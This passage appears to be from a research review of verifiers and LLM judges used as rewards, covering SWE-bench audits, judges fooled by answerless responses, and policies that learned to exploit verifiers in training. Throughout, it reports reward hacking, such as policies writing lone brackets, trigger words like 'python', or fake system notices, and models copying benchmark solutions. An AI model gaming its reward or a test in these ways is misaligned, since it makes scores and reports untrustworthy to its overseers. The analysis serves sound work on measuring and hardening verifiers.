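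OpenAI audited 138 of the tasks, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 26 they checked for features that the description didn't mention. The other seven had various problems.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the engineers were right about the 82 flawed tasks, at least 16.4% of the benchmark is flawed, even if the other 362 tasks are all sound. The selection also makes overly lenient tests hard to find. If a test accepts incomplete solutions, o3 is more likely to pass it every time, which would keep the task out of the audit. The audit could also miss an overly strict test if o3 had seen the original fix in its training data.

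The percentages count tasks, not solutions, so they aren't false negative rates. A flawed test can still correctly reject most of the solutions it receives. To estimate a false negative rate, OpenAI would have needed to label individual solutions, including some that passed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter examined all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 to be broken, and software engineers judged 249 to be broken. These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of all 731 tasks. The comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is 16.4% of all its tasks, rather than the 59.4% of audited tasks, although the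 two audits selected tasks in different ways.

The estimate of about 30% still depends on the filter, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks the filter had passed. If a tenth of those were broken, the estimate would rise by about six percentage points. Including some of them in the review would have shown how many broken tasks the filter missed. It would also have tested whether the reviewers were too ready to call a task broken, since every task they saw had already been flagged.

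Unlike the earlier audit, this one found many lenient tests. The engineers named low test coverage, which lets incomplete solutions pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the share broken in other ways is about 25% by the engineers' count and 23% by the agents'. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable, which is reasonably close to those figures.

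The best models nevertheless pass 80.3% of the public tasks, which would be impossible if a quarter of the tasks really couldn't be solved from their descriptions. Some models probably guess the missing details, and others may have seen the solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Copied solutions pass the tests because they are correct, so an audit that only checks verdicts would not count them as errors.

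## Testing model-based verifiers with responses that contain no answer

Most of the wrong responses in the benchmarks and audits so far are real attempts to solve the problem, with mistakes such as a dropped minus sign or an overlooked case. But a policy in training gets a reward for whatever the verifier accepts, so it may start writing text that doesn't attempt the problem at all, such as a single bracket. A benchmark without such text can't measure how a verifier handles it.

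Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that the fine-tuned R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers. But when the whole response was one particular punctuation mark, the verifier accepted it on 63% of problems.

A response that contains no answer can serve as a negative control, the laboratory term for a sample that lacks what a test is meant to detect. A verifier makes an error whenever it accepts such a response, so no annotator has to read it. A bare "yes" is an exception if the question has a yes-or-no answer. Negative controls don't measure false negatives, so a verifier that rejects every response would get a perfect score.

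### Thirteen kinds of response

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues paired 471 mathematics questions with 13 kinds of response. Two kinds, isolated symbols and long strings of random characters, came from a policy's output in one of their training runs. They added 11 more, including bare claims that the answer is correct, explanations with no working, and text phrased as an instruction to the verifier. For each question, they picked one response of each kind at random, giving 6,123 tests per verifier. The table shows the share of these responses that some of the verifiers accepted.

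| Verifier | Average over 13 kinds | Highest for any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.2% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.6% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.7% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 12.0% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.3% | 25.5% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (fine-tuned, generative) | 18.8% | 35.0% |
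| general-verifier (fine-tuned, generative) | 7.7% | 28.5% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia (fine-tuned, discriminative) | 0.4% | 1.1% |

The 77.9% is for responses that claim to explain why the answer is correct but never give an answer. The discriminative xVerify-3B-Ia accepted at most five of the 471 responses of any one kind.

Among the general Qwen2.5 models, the largest had an average rate about a fifth of the smallest's, but its highest rate was only slightly lower than the smallest's highest. Models of different sizes also failed on different kinds of response. The 14B model accepted 16.4% of claims wrapped in web-page markup, compared with 1.3% for the 72B model. The 72B model did worst on text made to look like a system message, with a rate of 10.0%, compared with 3.2% for the 14B model. One model passing the probe is therefore weak evidence that another size from the same family would pass.

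Huang and colleagues overstate some of their results when they conclude that all generative verifiers are highly vulnerable. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, averaged 1.6% and never exceeded 4.9%.

Two transcripts show how R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted responses that contained no answer. In one, the response was an opening bracket and the reference was 0.3. The verifier treated the bracket as the start of a set, filled in 0.3 as its only member, and judged the set equivalent to the number. In the other, the response was a string of random characters, which the verifier copied out and declared equivalent to the reference without comparing the two.

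This verifier accepted more of the responses than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model it was fine-tuned from. Fine-tuning may not be the only reason, because the two probably received different prompts. In the paper's other tests, the prompts for the fine-tuned verifiers included the question, while those for the general models contained only the two answers and an instruction to reject nonsense.

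### Comparison with contested honest answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used ten shorter responses. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were words or phrases, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, that introduce a solution but don't give one. They began the study after a policy in one of their training runs collapsed into writing such openings. They tested 12 judges on five datasets, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general reasoning.

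They also ran the judges on VerifyBench-Hard, Yan and colleagues' set of responses on which models disagreed, and reported accuracy and macro F1. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong responses, where F1 combines precision and recall. The set has 709 wrong responses and 291 correct ones, so these two figures are enough to calculate how many of each a judge misjudged. The next table compares the false positive rates calculated this way with the rates on responses that contain no answer.

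| Judge | Contested wrong responses accepted | No answer: average accepted | No answer: highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 19% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 47% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 4% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Omni-Judge (fine-tuned) | 20% | 14.3% | 54.1% |
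| general-verifier (fine-tuned) | 56% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM (fine-tuned) | 11% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-32B (fine-tuned) | 2% | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM-7B (fine-tuned) | 11% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

All seven general-purpose judges accepted a larger share of the responses with no answer than of the contested wrong ones, while all five fine-tuned judges accepted a smaller share. Qwen2.5-72B's results on VerifyBench-Hard are the most misleading. It looks strict there because it rejected 44% of the correct responses and accepted 13% of the wrong ones, but it accepted two thirds of the responses with no answer.

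Huang and colleagues suggest that xVerify did so well because it writes no reasoning that a response could steer, and because its training taught it only to separate correct answers from wrong ones. The results for two other models make the training the more likely explanation. Qwen2.5-72B also gave its verdict without reasoning in this test, so a direct verdict is not enough protection. But Multi-sub RM, which another team fine-tuned on labelled responses to output a verdict directly, accepted only 1.1%.

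When Zhao and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B's average fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Judge size and the question in the prompt

The two studies had conflicting results on whether larger judges are safer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted about five times as many responses with no answer as Qwen2.5-7B in Zhao and colleagues' test, but only a third as many in Huang and colleagues' probe. Differences in the prompts probably explain most of this conflict. Zhao and colleagues normally included the question in the prompt, but also repeated the test without it.

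| Dataset | 72B, with question | 72B, without | 7B, with question | 7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

Without the question, the larger model did at least as well as the smaller one on all three mathematics sets, which matches Huang and colleagues' results. One possible reason is that a strong judge that sees the question solves it, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and accepts the response without checking it. That would fit Qwen2.5-72B's high false-positive rate on GSM8K, the easiest set. It fits Llama-3-70B less well, because its rate was highest on AIME, the hardest set.

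Leaving the question out of the verifier's prompt doesn't reliably prevent false acceptances. Without it, Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half the responses on NaturalReasoning. When Lyu and colleagues left the question out of Qwen2.5-7B's prompt, the model accepted one symbol on 69% of problems and one opening phrase on 86%. Liu and colleagues' examples also showed that a judge sometimes needs the question.

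In Zhao and colleagues' test, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5B) accepted the fewest responses in its family. But its verdicts agreed with human labels barely more often than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.10), so its low acceptance rate doesn't show that it was an accurate verifier.

### Retraining a judge on truncated responses

Zhao and colleagues trained the two Master-RM judges to reject responses that start a solution without reaching an answer. They sampled 20,000 of the 160,000 labelled responses used for Multi-sub RM and had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step response to each sampled question. They kept only the first sentence of each new response, which usually states a plan and gives no answer. The researchers labelled these sentences as wrong, added them to the original 160,000 responses, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the combined data. None of the added sentences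 was identical to a test response.

Master-RM-7B accepted 0.1% of the test responses, compared with 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Most of that improvement probably came from the ordinary labelled data, because Multi-sub RM, which was trained without the fragments but is otherwise the same, accepted only 1.1%. The fragments helped most on NaturalReasoning, where the average acceptance rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. The fine-tuned judges also used their own prompts, which may account for part of their advantage over the base model.

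Training on so many extra rejections does not appear to have made the judge too strict. By the same calculation from accuracy and macro F1, Master-RM-7B rejected 81 of the 291 correct responses on VerifyBench-Hard, and Multi-sub RM rejected 96.

Gupta and Joshi point out that this defence has been tested only offline, not with a policy training against the judge. They also describe judges that another team retrained on responses known to fool them. A new search still found responses that those judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

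### Results for newer judges

Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models released in 2026 on the same 471 questions that Huang and colleagues used. They tried 14 fixed responses, each of a different kind. Qwen3.8-27B accepted an opening phrase on 1.5% of questions and a single word on 0.4%, and never accepted the other responses. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which they ran with its reasoning mode off, accepted one symbol on 84.7% of questions, an opening phrase on 3.2% and a false system notice on 0.6%.

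Averaged over the 14 responses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's rate is about 6%. Without that one symbol, the average would have been about 0.3%, and the judge would have looked almost faultless. Averaging over responses of one kind can also hide a high rate for a single response. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.3% of the isolated symbols in Huang and colleagues' probe, which drew at random from several symbols. On the same questions, it accepted the single symbol chosen by Lyu and colleagues 69% of the time.

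*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b as a grader on 473 constructed cases. The model accepted all 197 correct answers and rejected all 176 wrong answers that contained some text. Its only errors were on the 100 empty answers, of which it accepted three (two for AIME questions and one for MATH), a rate of 3% with a 95% interval of about 1% to 8.5%. These errors didn't affect the study's results, because the program that loads the answers marks empty ones as incorrect.

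A judge can also give credit for missing content when the rest of the response is sound. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a test in which each response contains some of a list of required elements. Each missing element is replaced with wrong content 65% of the time and left blank otherwise. The judge gave credit for 10.4% of the missing elements and denied it for only 0.1% of those present. The 10.4% covers both blanks and wrong content, so the judge would be crediting about 30% of blanks if every error came from a blank, or 16% of the wrong content if every error came from wrong content.

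### Acceptance rates and how often such responses occur

An acceptance rate of 84.7% applies only when the policy writes that particular symbol. To estimate how many wrong rewards result, a developer also needs to know how often that happens:

share of all responses wrongly accepted = share of responses of that kind × acceptance rate

Lyu and colleagues found only 19 examples of their 14 kinds of answerless response among 174,760 responses from an untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B policy, or about one in 9,200. Even if a judge accepted all 19, the policy's measured accuracy would rise by about 0.01 percentage points, so these errors hardly matter when scoring a model that has not been trained against the judge.

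Empty responses can be much more common. In Gupta and colleagues' study, Qwen3-14B returned nothing in 358 of 3,000 attempts at science questions (12%), perhaps because it ran out of tokens while reasoning. If a grader saw those responses and accepted 3% of them, it would wrongly accept about 0.36% of all responses. That is over 30 times the share it would wrongly accept in Lyu and colleagues' data if it accepted all 19 responses there.

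Training can change how often a policy writes a given kind of response. If the policy learned to write only the symbol that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepts, it would earn a reward on about 85% of questions like those in the test without solving any. The highest acceptance rate indicates how much a policy could gain from a known weakness, but not how likely the policy is to find that weakness. In Lyu and colleagues' training runs, the acceptance rate multiplied by the response's frequency at the start of training predicted exploitation better than the acceptance rate alone.

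Developers can measure the starting frequency by sampling the policy, but small samples can't rule out a rare response. If none of 4,000 responses is of a given kind, its frequency could still be as high as 0.075% by the rule of three. At that rate, a training step with 1,024 responses would contain nearly one on average. To show that such a response occurs less than once in 100 steps, a developer would need to sample about 300,000 responses without finding one.

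The highest false positive rate in a test is only the highest among the responses the testers tried. Gupta and Joshi report that a targeted search found responses with false positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. They call this an upper bound, since more realistic additions to a response reached 27.5–58% on Llama-based judges and at most 23% on Qwen- and Gemma-based judges.

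Running a rule-based checker first and sending only its rejections to the judge doesn't stop the judge from accepting responses with no answer, because the checker correctly rejects those responses and so passes them to the judge. Giving empty responses a reward of 0 before they reach the judge would prevent the errors that Gupta and colleagues found. Requiring a boxed answer would block more responses with no answer, but a policy could still put a symbol or a claim of correctness inside the box.

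## A verifier that improved on labelled data and failed in training

Probing a verifier with responses that contain no answer can't show whether a policy will write such responses in training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (later retitled *From Accuracy to Robustness*), tested several verifiers on labelled answers and then used them to train policies. Fine-tuning improved one verifier's results on the labelled answers, but a policy trained against the fine-tuned verifier learned to earn rewards by writing a single bracket.

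### Labelled answers from four datasets

Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 questions each from MATH, DeepScaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1, four mathematics datasets that developers use for RLVR. They collected two responses to each question, using two models that write short solutions and two that reason at length. GPT-4o then labelled each of the 8,000 extracted answers by comparing it with the reference answer.

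To check the labels, two people judged 200 of the answers, and they agreed closely with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa of 0.933). A larger check of 1,000 answers in later versions of the paper gave almost the same result. But all these answers came from models trying to solve the problem, so the check is weak evidence about how GPT-4o would label a bracket. The labels also leave out extraction failures. If the extraction program took the wrong text from a correct response, GPT-4o would label that text as wrong.

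The researchers ran three rule-based checkers on the answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest reasoning model of the four. All three had precision of about 99% or higher on every dataset. The next table gives their recall.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
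| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

The 86% average recall in the paper's introduction and the 78% in its discussion of difficult datasets are both for the checker from the VERL training library, which compares strings. The training runs used Math-Verify, whose average false negative rate is half as high (7% instead of 14%). Rule-based checkers did much worse outside mathematics. Math-Verify recognised only 47% of the correct answers in WebInstruct-Verified, which includes physics and finance.

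Some of the wrong rejections depend on the question. One question asks for an angle, and the rules rejected 45° because the reference was π/4. Math-Verify had lower recall on answers from the two long-reasoning models than on those from the weaker models. Huang and colleagues suggest that stronger models solve questions whose answers the rules can't handle. If so, a checker's false negative rate could rise as a policy improves.

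### Re-examining only the rejections

A rule-based checker is nearly always right when it accepts an answer, so a second check is most useful for the answers it rejects. Huang and colleagues built hybrid verifiers on this principle. Math-Verify checks every answer, and a language model re-examines only those that Math-Verify rejects, much as TinyV does. The hybrid accepts an answer if either component does.

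The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, with 1,024 questions per batch and eight responses to each. They did not use a KL penalty, which normally discourages a policy from drifting far from its starting model.

The untrained policy averaged 41.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. Training with Math-Verify alone raised its average to 55.0%, and training with a hybrid of Math-Verify and a language model raised it to 57.3%. The language model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training as a verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, the hybrid added 25.7% to the training time.

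The gain of 2.3 points is fairly large, since the hybrid's recall on DeepScaleR was only about three points higher than Math-Verify's (96.8% compared with 93.5%). Some of the gain may be due to chance, because the researchers appear to have run each combination only once. Each run used 32 H100 processors for about three days.

### Fine-tuning the small verifier

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to give shorter and more accurate judgements. They took another 1,000 questions from DeepScaleR, had the 32B model write eight responses to each, and had GPT-4o label the responses. The small model then produced several judgements, and the researchers kept those whose verdict matched GPT-4o's. Training on about 20,000 of these judgements produced R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B.

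Matching verdicts is a loose filter because it would keep a judgement that declared two answers equivalent without comparing them, as long as they were equivalent. The answers also came from a capable model attempting the problems, so few, if any, would have been empty or meaningless. Either the loose filter or the scarcity of such answers could help explain what happened later in training.

The next table shows each language model's results on the answers that Math-Verify rejected, and the complete hybrid's results on all answers. The figures are averages over the four datasets.

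| Added to Math-Verify | Rejected answers: precision | Rejected answers: recall | All answers: precision | All answers: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | – | 99.5% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 49% | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 73% | 62% | 98.1% | 96.8% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 90% | 78% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| general-verifier | 90% | 86% | 99.1% | 98.8% |

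Fine-tuning raised precision on the rejected answers from 68% to 73% and recall from 49% to 62%. The complete hybrid gained only about one point of recall and almost no precision. Most of the gain in precision on the rejected answers came from Skywork-OR1, where precision rose from 52% to 66%. On DeepScaleR, which the researchers used for the main training runs, precision fell from 70% to 69%.

Precision rose after fine-tuning because the verifier recognised more of the correct answers, not because it accepted fewer wrong ones. Random guessing had a precision of 17% on the rejected answers, so roughly one in six of them was correct. With that share, the published figures imply a false positive rate of about 5% both before and after fine-tuning.

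### Training reward and oracle reward

When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against the hybrid with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the training reward surged after about 450 iterations. To check whether the policy had improved, they had each checkpoint answer 1,000 training questions and used GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers to calculate an oracle reward.

If the two verifiers judge the same responses and the oracle is always right, the difference between the average rewards depends only on the training verifier's errors:

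training reward − oracle reward = share of responses wrongly accepted − share wrongly rejected

After iteration 450, the training reward rose far above the oracle reward, which fell steeply towards the end of the run. Benchmark accuracy also fell. The policy had learned to write isolated symbols and long random strings, which the researchers later included in their probe. The language model verifier accepted these often enough that writing them increased the training reward.

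The paper's main results table doesn't show the collapse, because it gives the best score from each run. The best score for this run was 55.6%, slightly better than the 55.0% for Math-Verify alone. But a developer who kept the checkpoint with the highest training reward would probably have chosen one saved after the policy began writing brackets.

If each iteration used a full batch, the policy had generated about 3.7 million responses by iteration 450. Even if none of the 8,000 labelled answers was a single bracket, the policy could have generated that answer hundreds of times before the surge.

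GRPO can also reinforce brackets even if the verifier accepts only some of them. The fine-tuned verifier accepted about 30% of the isolated symbols in the probe, while policies at this stage were earning rewards on roughly half their responses. Writing a bracket would therefore lower the policy's expected reward on a question it usually solves. But on a question it never solves, all its real attempts get 0, so GRPO gives a positive weight to any bracket the verifier accepts. The policy may therefore have started to exploit the verifier on the hardest questions.

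Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on Skywork-OR1 and WebInstruct-Verified with the same policy model. The table gives the best result from each run. The Skywork-OR1 results are from the same six benchmarks, and the WebInstruct-Verified results are from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Verifier used in training | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| none (untrained policy) | 41.0% | 36.4% |
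| Math-Verify | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Math-Verify and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| Math-Verify and general-verifier | 60.6% | 45.0% |

The training reward diverged from the oracle reward again with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, by step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and after about 200 steps on WebInstruct-Verified, so the first collapse was probably not a one-off. The gap on WebInstruct-Verified reached about 0.2. If the training reward was 0.6 at that point, at least a third of the accepted answers were wrong by the oracle's judgement, since any wrong rejections would have narrowed the gap. On the labelled mathematics answers, under 2% of the hybrid's acceptances had been wrong.

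GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so its scores are less informative than the reward curves. The difference between 35.9% and 36.4% is one question, and general-verifier leads Math-Verify by seven questions.

### Verifiers that the policy did not exploit

The policy did not exploit DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, although this untrained verifier had also done badly in the probe. It accepted 23.6% of isolated symbols and 20.8% of random strings, compared with 29.5% and 10.6% for the fine-tuned version. Nobody could have predicted from these rates alone that the policy would exploit only the fine-tuned verifier.

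Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were not strong enough to exploit the untrained verifier. This is hard to reconcile with the other run, in which the same policy model, trained on the same questions, learned to write a bracket. Chance explains the difference at least as well, because a policy learns such an exploit only if it tries a symbol on a question where the verifier rewards it, and the verifier accepts that symbol often enough. The rate for isolated symbols is also an average over several symbols, and the two verifiers may have accepted different ones. The verifiers' prompts probably differed too.

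The researchers also trained a policy with xVerify-3B-Ia, the discriminative verifier that had accepted almost none of the responses in the probe. Between steps 50 and 550, the training reward rose from 0.433 to 0.556 and never exceeded the oracle reward by more than 0.004. The policy's score on AIME 2024 rose from 6.9% to 21.7%, with a dip mid-run. However, the last published checkpoint is only about 100 steps past the point where the policy trained with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B began to exploit it.

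Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in the gap, so it can be small even when the verifier makes both kinds of error. On the labelled DeepScaleR answers, the hybrid with xVerify-3B-Ia rejected 2.3% of the correct ones. If it rejected correct answers at the same rate at step 550, it wrongly rejected about 1.3% of all responses, and the gap of 0.003 implies that it wrongly accepted about 1.6%. Nearly 3% of the rewarded responses would then be wrong. That is still a low exploitation rate, but it is several times higher than one would infer from the gap alone.

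Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative verifiers over generative ones, partly because of this run, but xVerify-3B-Ia also has twice as many parameters as R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B and different training data. They also found no exploitation of general-verifier, a fine-tuned generative model that had done badly on parts of the probe. In the runs by Aggarwal and colleagues, general-verifier worked well as a reward on DeepScaleR but left the policy worse than before on the Principia Collection.

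### xVerify as a reward

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), who developed *xVerify*, had tested it as a reward themselves. They fine-tuned 14 verifiers on about 43,000 labelled responses to mathematics, multiple-choice, short-answer and classification questions. GPT-4o labelled each original response twice, and people checked the difficult mathematics and any response on which the two labels disagreed. The training data also included rewritten answers, such as equivalent expressions and reworded final sentences.

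On a test set that people had labelled in full, xVerify-7B-I was 97.5% accurate and Math-Verify 65.9%. The gap was much smaller on mathematics questions, at 96.4% against 86.7%. On classification questions, Math-Verify had an F1 score of zero, which means it marked no correct answers as correct.

Chen, Yu and colleagues then trained two policies with each verifier and hand-labelled the policies' answers on seven benchmarks, so verifier errors could not affect the final scores.

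| Policy | Before training | Trained with Math-Verify | Trained with xVerify-7B-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6% | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 57.2% | 60.4% | 61.2% |

A lead of more than 30 points in accuracy translated into a lead of only 0.8 points for both policies, and even that may be due to chance. Most of the benchmark scores are consistent with tests of 250 questions, and with seven tests of that size, a 0.8-point difference in the average is within the sampling error. The researchers attribute the modest gain to the small scale of the experiment and the policies' limited ability. They also report that xVerify reached high accuracy in fewer steps.

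The policies' behaviour suggests another reason. Policies trained against Math-Verify learned to put every final answer in a box. Chen, Yu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the boxes helped Math-Verify accept correct answers that it would otherwise have rejected. Its accuracy on responses in many formats therefore underestimates how well it judges a policy that has learned to box its answers. Training against R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B had the opposite effect, because the policy learned to produce responses that the verifier misjudged.

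### One policy model and a fallible oracle

All the training runs that Huang and colleagues describe start from Qwen2.5-7B, and the verifier that failed is also a Qwen model. A different policy might exploit the bracket sooner, later or not at all. This weakness is common in the field. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model.

The small number of runs weakens the evidence for the verifiers that did not fail more than the evidence for the one that did. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B failed on all three datasets, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and xVerify-3B-Ia each appear to have had only one run. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. If a verifier failed in half of its runs, the chance of seeing no failure would be one in two with a single run and one in eight with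 three.

The oracle, GPT-4o, may also have wrongly accepted some of the policy's brackets. It agreed closely with people on ordinary answers, but in Zhao and colleagues' test it sometimes accepted responses that contained no answer. Such errors would make the oracle reward too high, so the collapse would still be real and the decline would be steeper than the curve shows.

It is less certain that the healthy runs were sound, because a response that fools both GPT-4o and the training verifier leaves no gap between the two rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained against reasoning judges and learned to write text that also fooled the more trusted judge used to check them. Benchmark scores rose during the xVerify run, so this is unlikely to have happened there on a large scale. Having people label a few hundred responses from the last checkpoint would have tested this more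 directly and given separate false positive and false negative rates.

Some tasks allow an oracle that makes no errors. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses decisions simple enough for a program to list every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a set of facts that settles the decision but would not if any fact were removed. The policy has to cite the facts behind a decision. One deliberately weakened verifier rewarded it for citing enough facts without properly penalising unnecessary ones, and the policy learned to pad its citations. The true reward was lower than with training on the exact reward in every replication run, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. Because the oracle is exact, oracle errors can't explain the result. However, the task is much simpler than judging free-form mathematics, and the researchers chose the verifier's weakness.

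### Similar failures in 2026

Several studies from 2026 found the same pattern with other verifiers, although they didn't repeat Huang and colleagues' comparisons. Moya and colleagues derived conditions under which the verifier's reward rises while correctness falls, and produced this result in a language model. A correction to the training reversed the effect. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a strong judge's rewards stayed close to those of a reference panel throughout training, while a weak judge increasingly gave credit that the panel would not have.

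*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports a similar failure when its verifier was used as a reward. Some search tasks require the agent to take only one action that changes anything, such as sending a message, and a language model judges the content. The agent learned to fill this action with strings that looked like increasingly complex code, and the judge accepted them. After a general check on the style of the text was added, the exploit stopped and no further reward hacking was seen. *Gaia2* had tested the verifier by altering correct actions in ways that should or should not change the verdict, but such alterations are unlikely to produce the kind of text that the agent learned to write.

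## Planted verifier errors and what a policy learns from them

Huang and colleagues discovered their verifier's weakness only after a policy had exploited it, so they couldn't vary the weakness and see what changed. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a verifier that otherwise makes none. Their main training runs differ only in the planted error, and they know which rewards are wrong.

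### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

The policies had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program generates each problem with its answer, so an exact oracle reward is available at every step. Egashira and colleagues set the difficulty so that untrained models solved about 20% of the problems and models trained with correct rewards solved about 90%. They trained the policies for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, sampling four responses to each of 64 new problems per step.

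Some of the planted errors were random, meaning they depended only on whether the response was correct. For example, one verifier accepted every wrong response with the same probability. Other errors were systematic, meaning they depended on some feature of the response, such as whether it contained the word "python". A policy can learn to trigger only the systematic errors, for example by writing "python".

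The table gives the accuracy of two models after training. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the test problems and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| random: accepts half of all wrong responses | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| random: rejects half of all correct responses | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| rejects correct responses that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
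| accepts any answer within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random false positives at a rate of 50% lowered Qwen's score by only 3.4 points, although that rate would look very bad in any of the benchmarks described earlier. False positives that the policy could trigger did far more harm.

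The two trigger words had different effects because the policies learned different habits along with them. With "Certainly", the policy began its response with the word and then solved the problem, mostly correctly. Once every response to a question earned a reward of 1, the normalised rewards were all zero and the policy stopped improving. With "python", the policy wrote what looked like Python code, which was never run, and then put an arbitrary number in the box. Training rewarded this habit, and the policy lost its ability to do the arithmetic.

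If a trained policy writes the trigger in every response, the verifier's false positive rate is 100% whether the trigger is "Certainly" or "python". In the Qwen runs, however, the exploitation rate is about 36% for "Certainly" and over 99% for "python". For the verifier that accepted half of all wrong responses at random, the exploitation rate works out at about 10%. A false positive rate measured on the trained policy's responses therefore doesn't show how many of the rewards are wrong.

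A verifier with a lower initial false positive rate can also do more harm. When the researchers halved the range of accepted answers, keeping only the half above or the half below the correct answer, the initial false positive rate fell. But training went worse than with the full range, especially for OLMo3-7B, probably because the verifier now rewarded the policy for consistently overestimating or underestimating.

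In a separate test with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy stalled even with a tolerance of one part in 10,000, which is the tolerance used in the cascade that Xin audited. Larger tolerances made accuracy fall. The problems in this test have decimal answers, so a model can easily be off by less than the tolerance.

The policies learned to avoid most of the planted false negatives. One verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false negative rate started near 100%. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language-detection program misidentify the language. Both then learned the arithmetic, though more slowly.

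The general pattern held over three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

### Which triggers a policy learns

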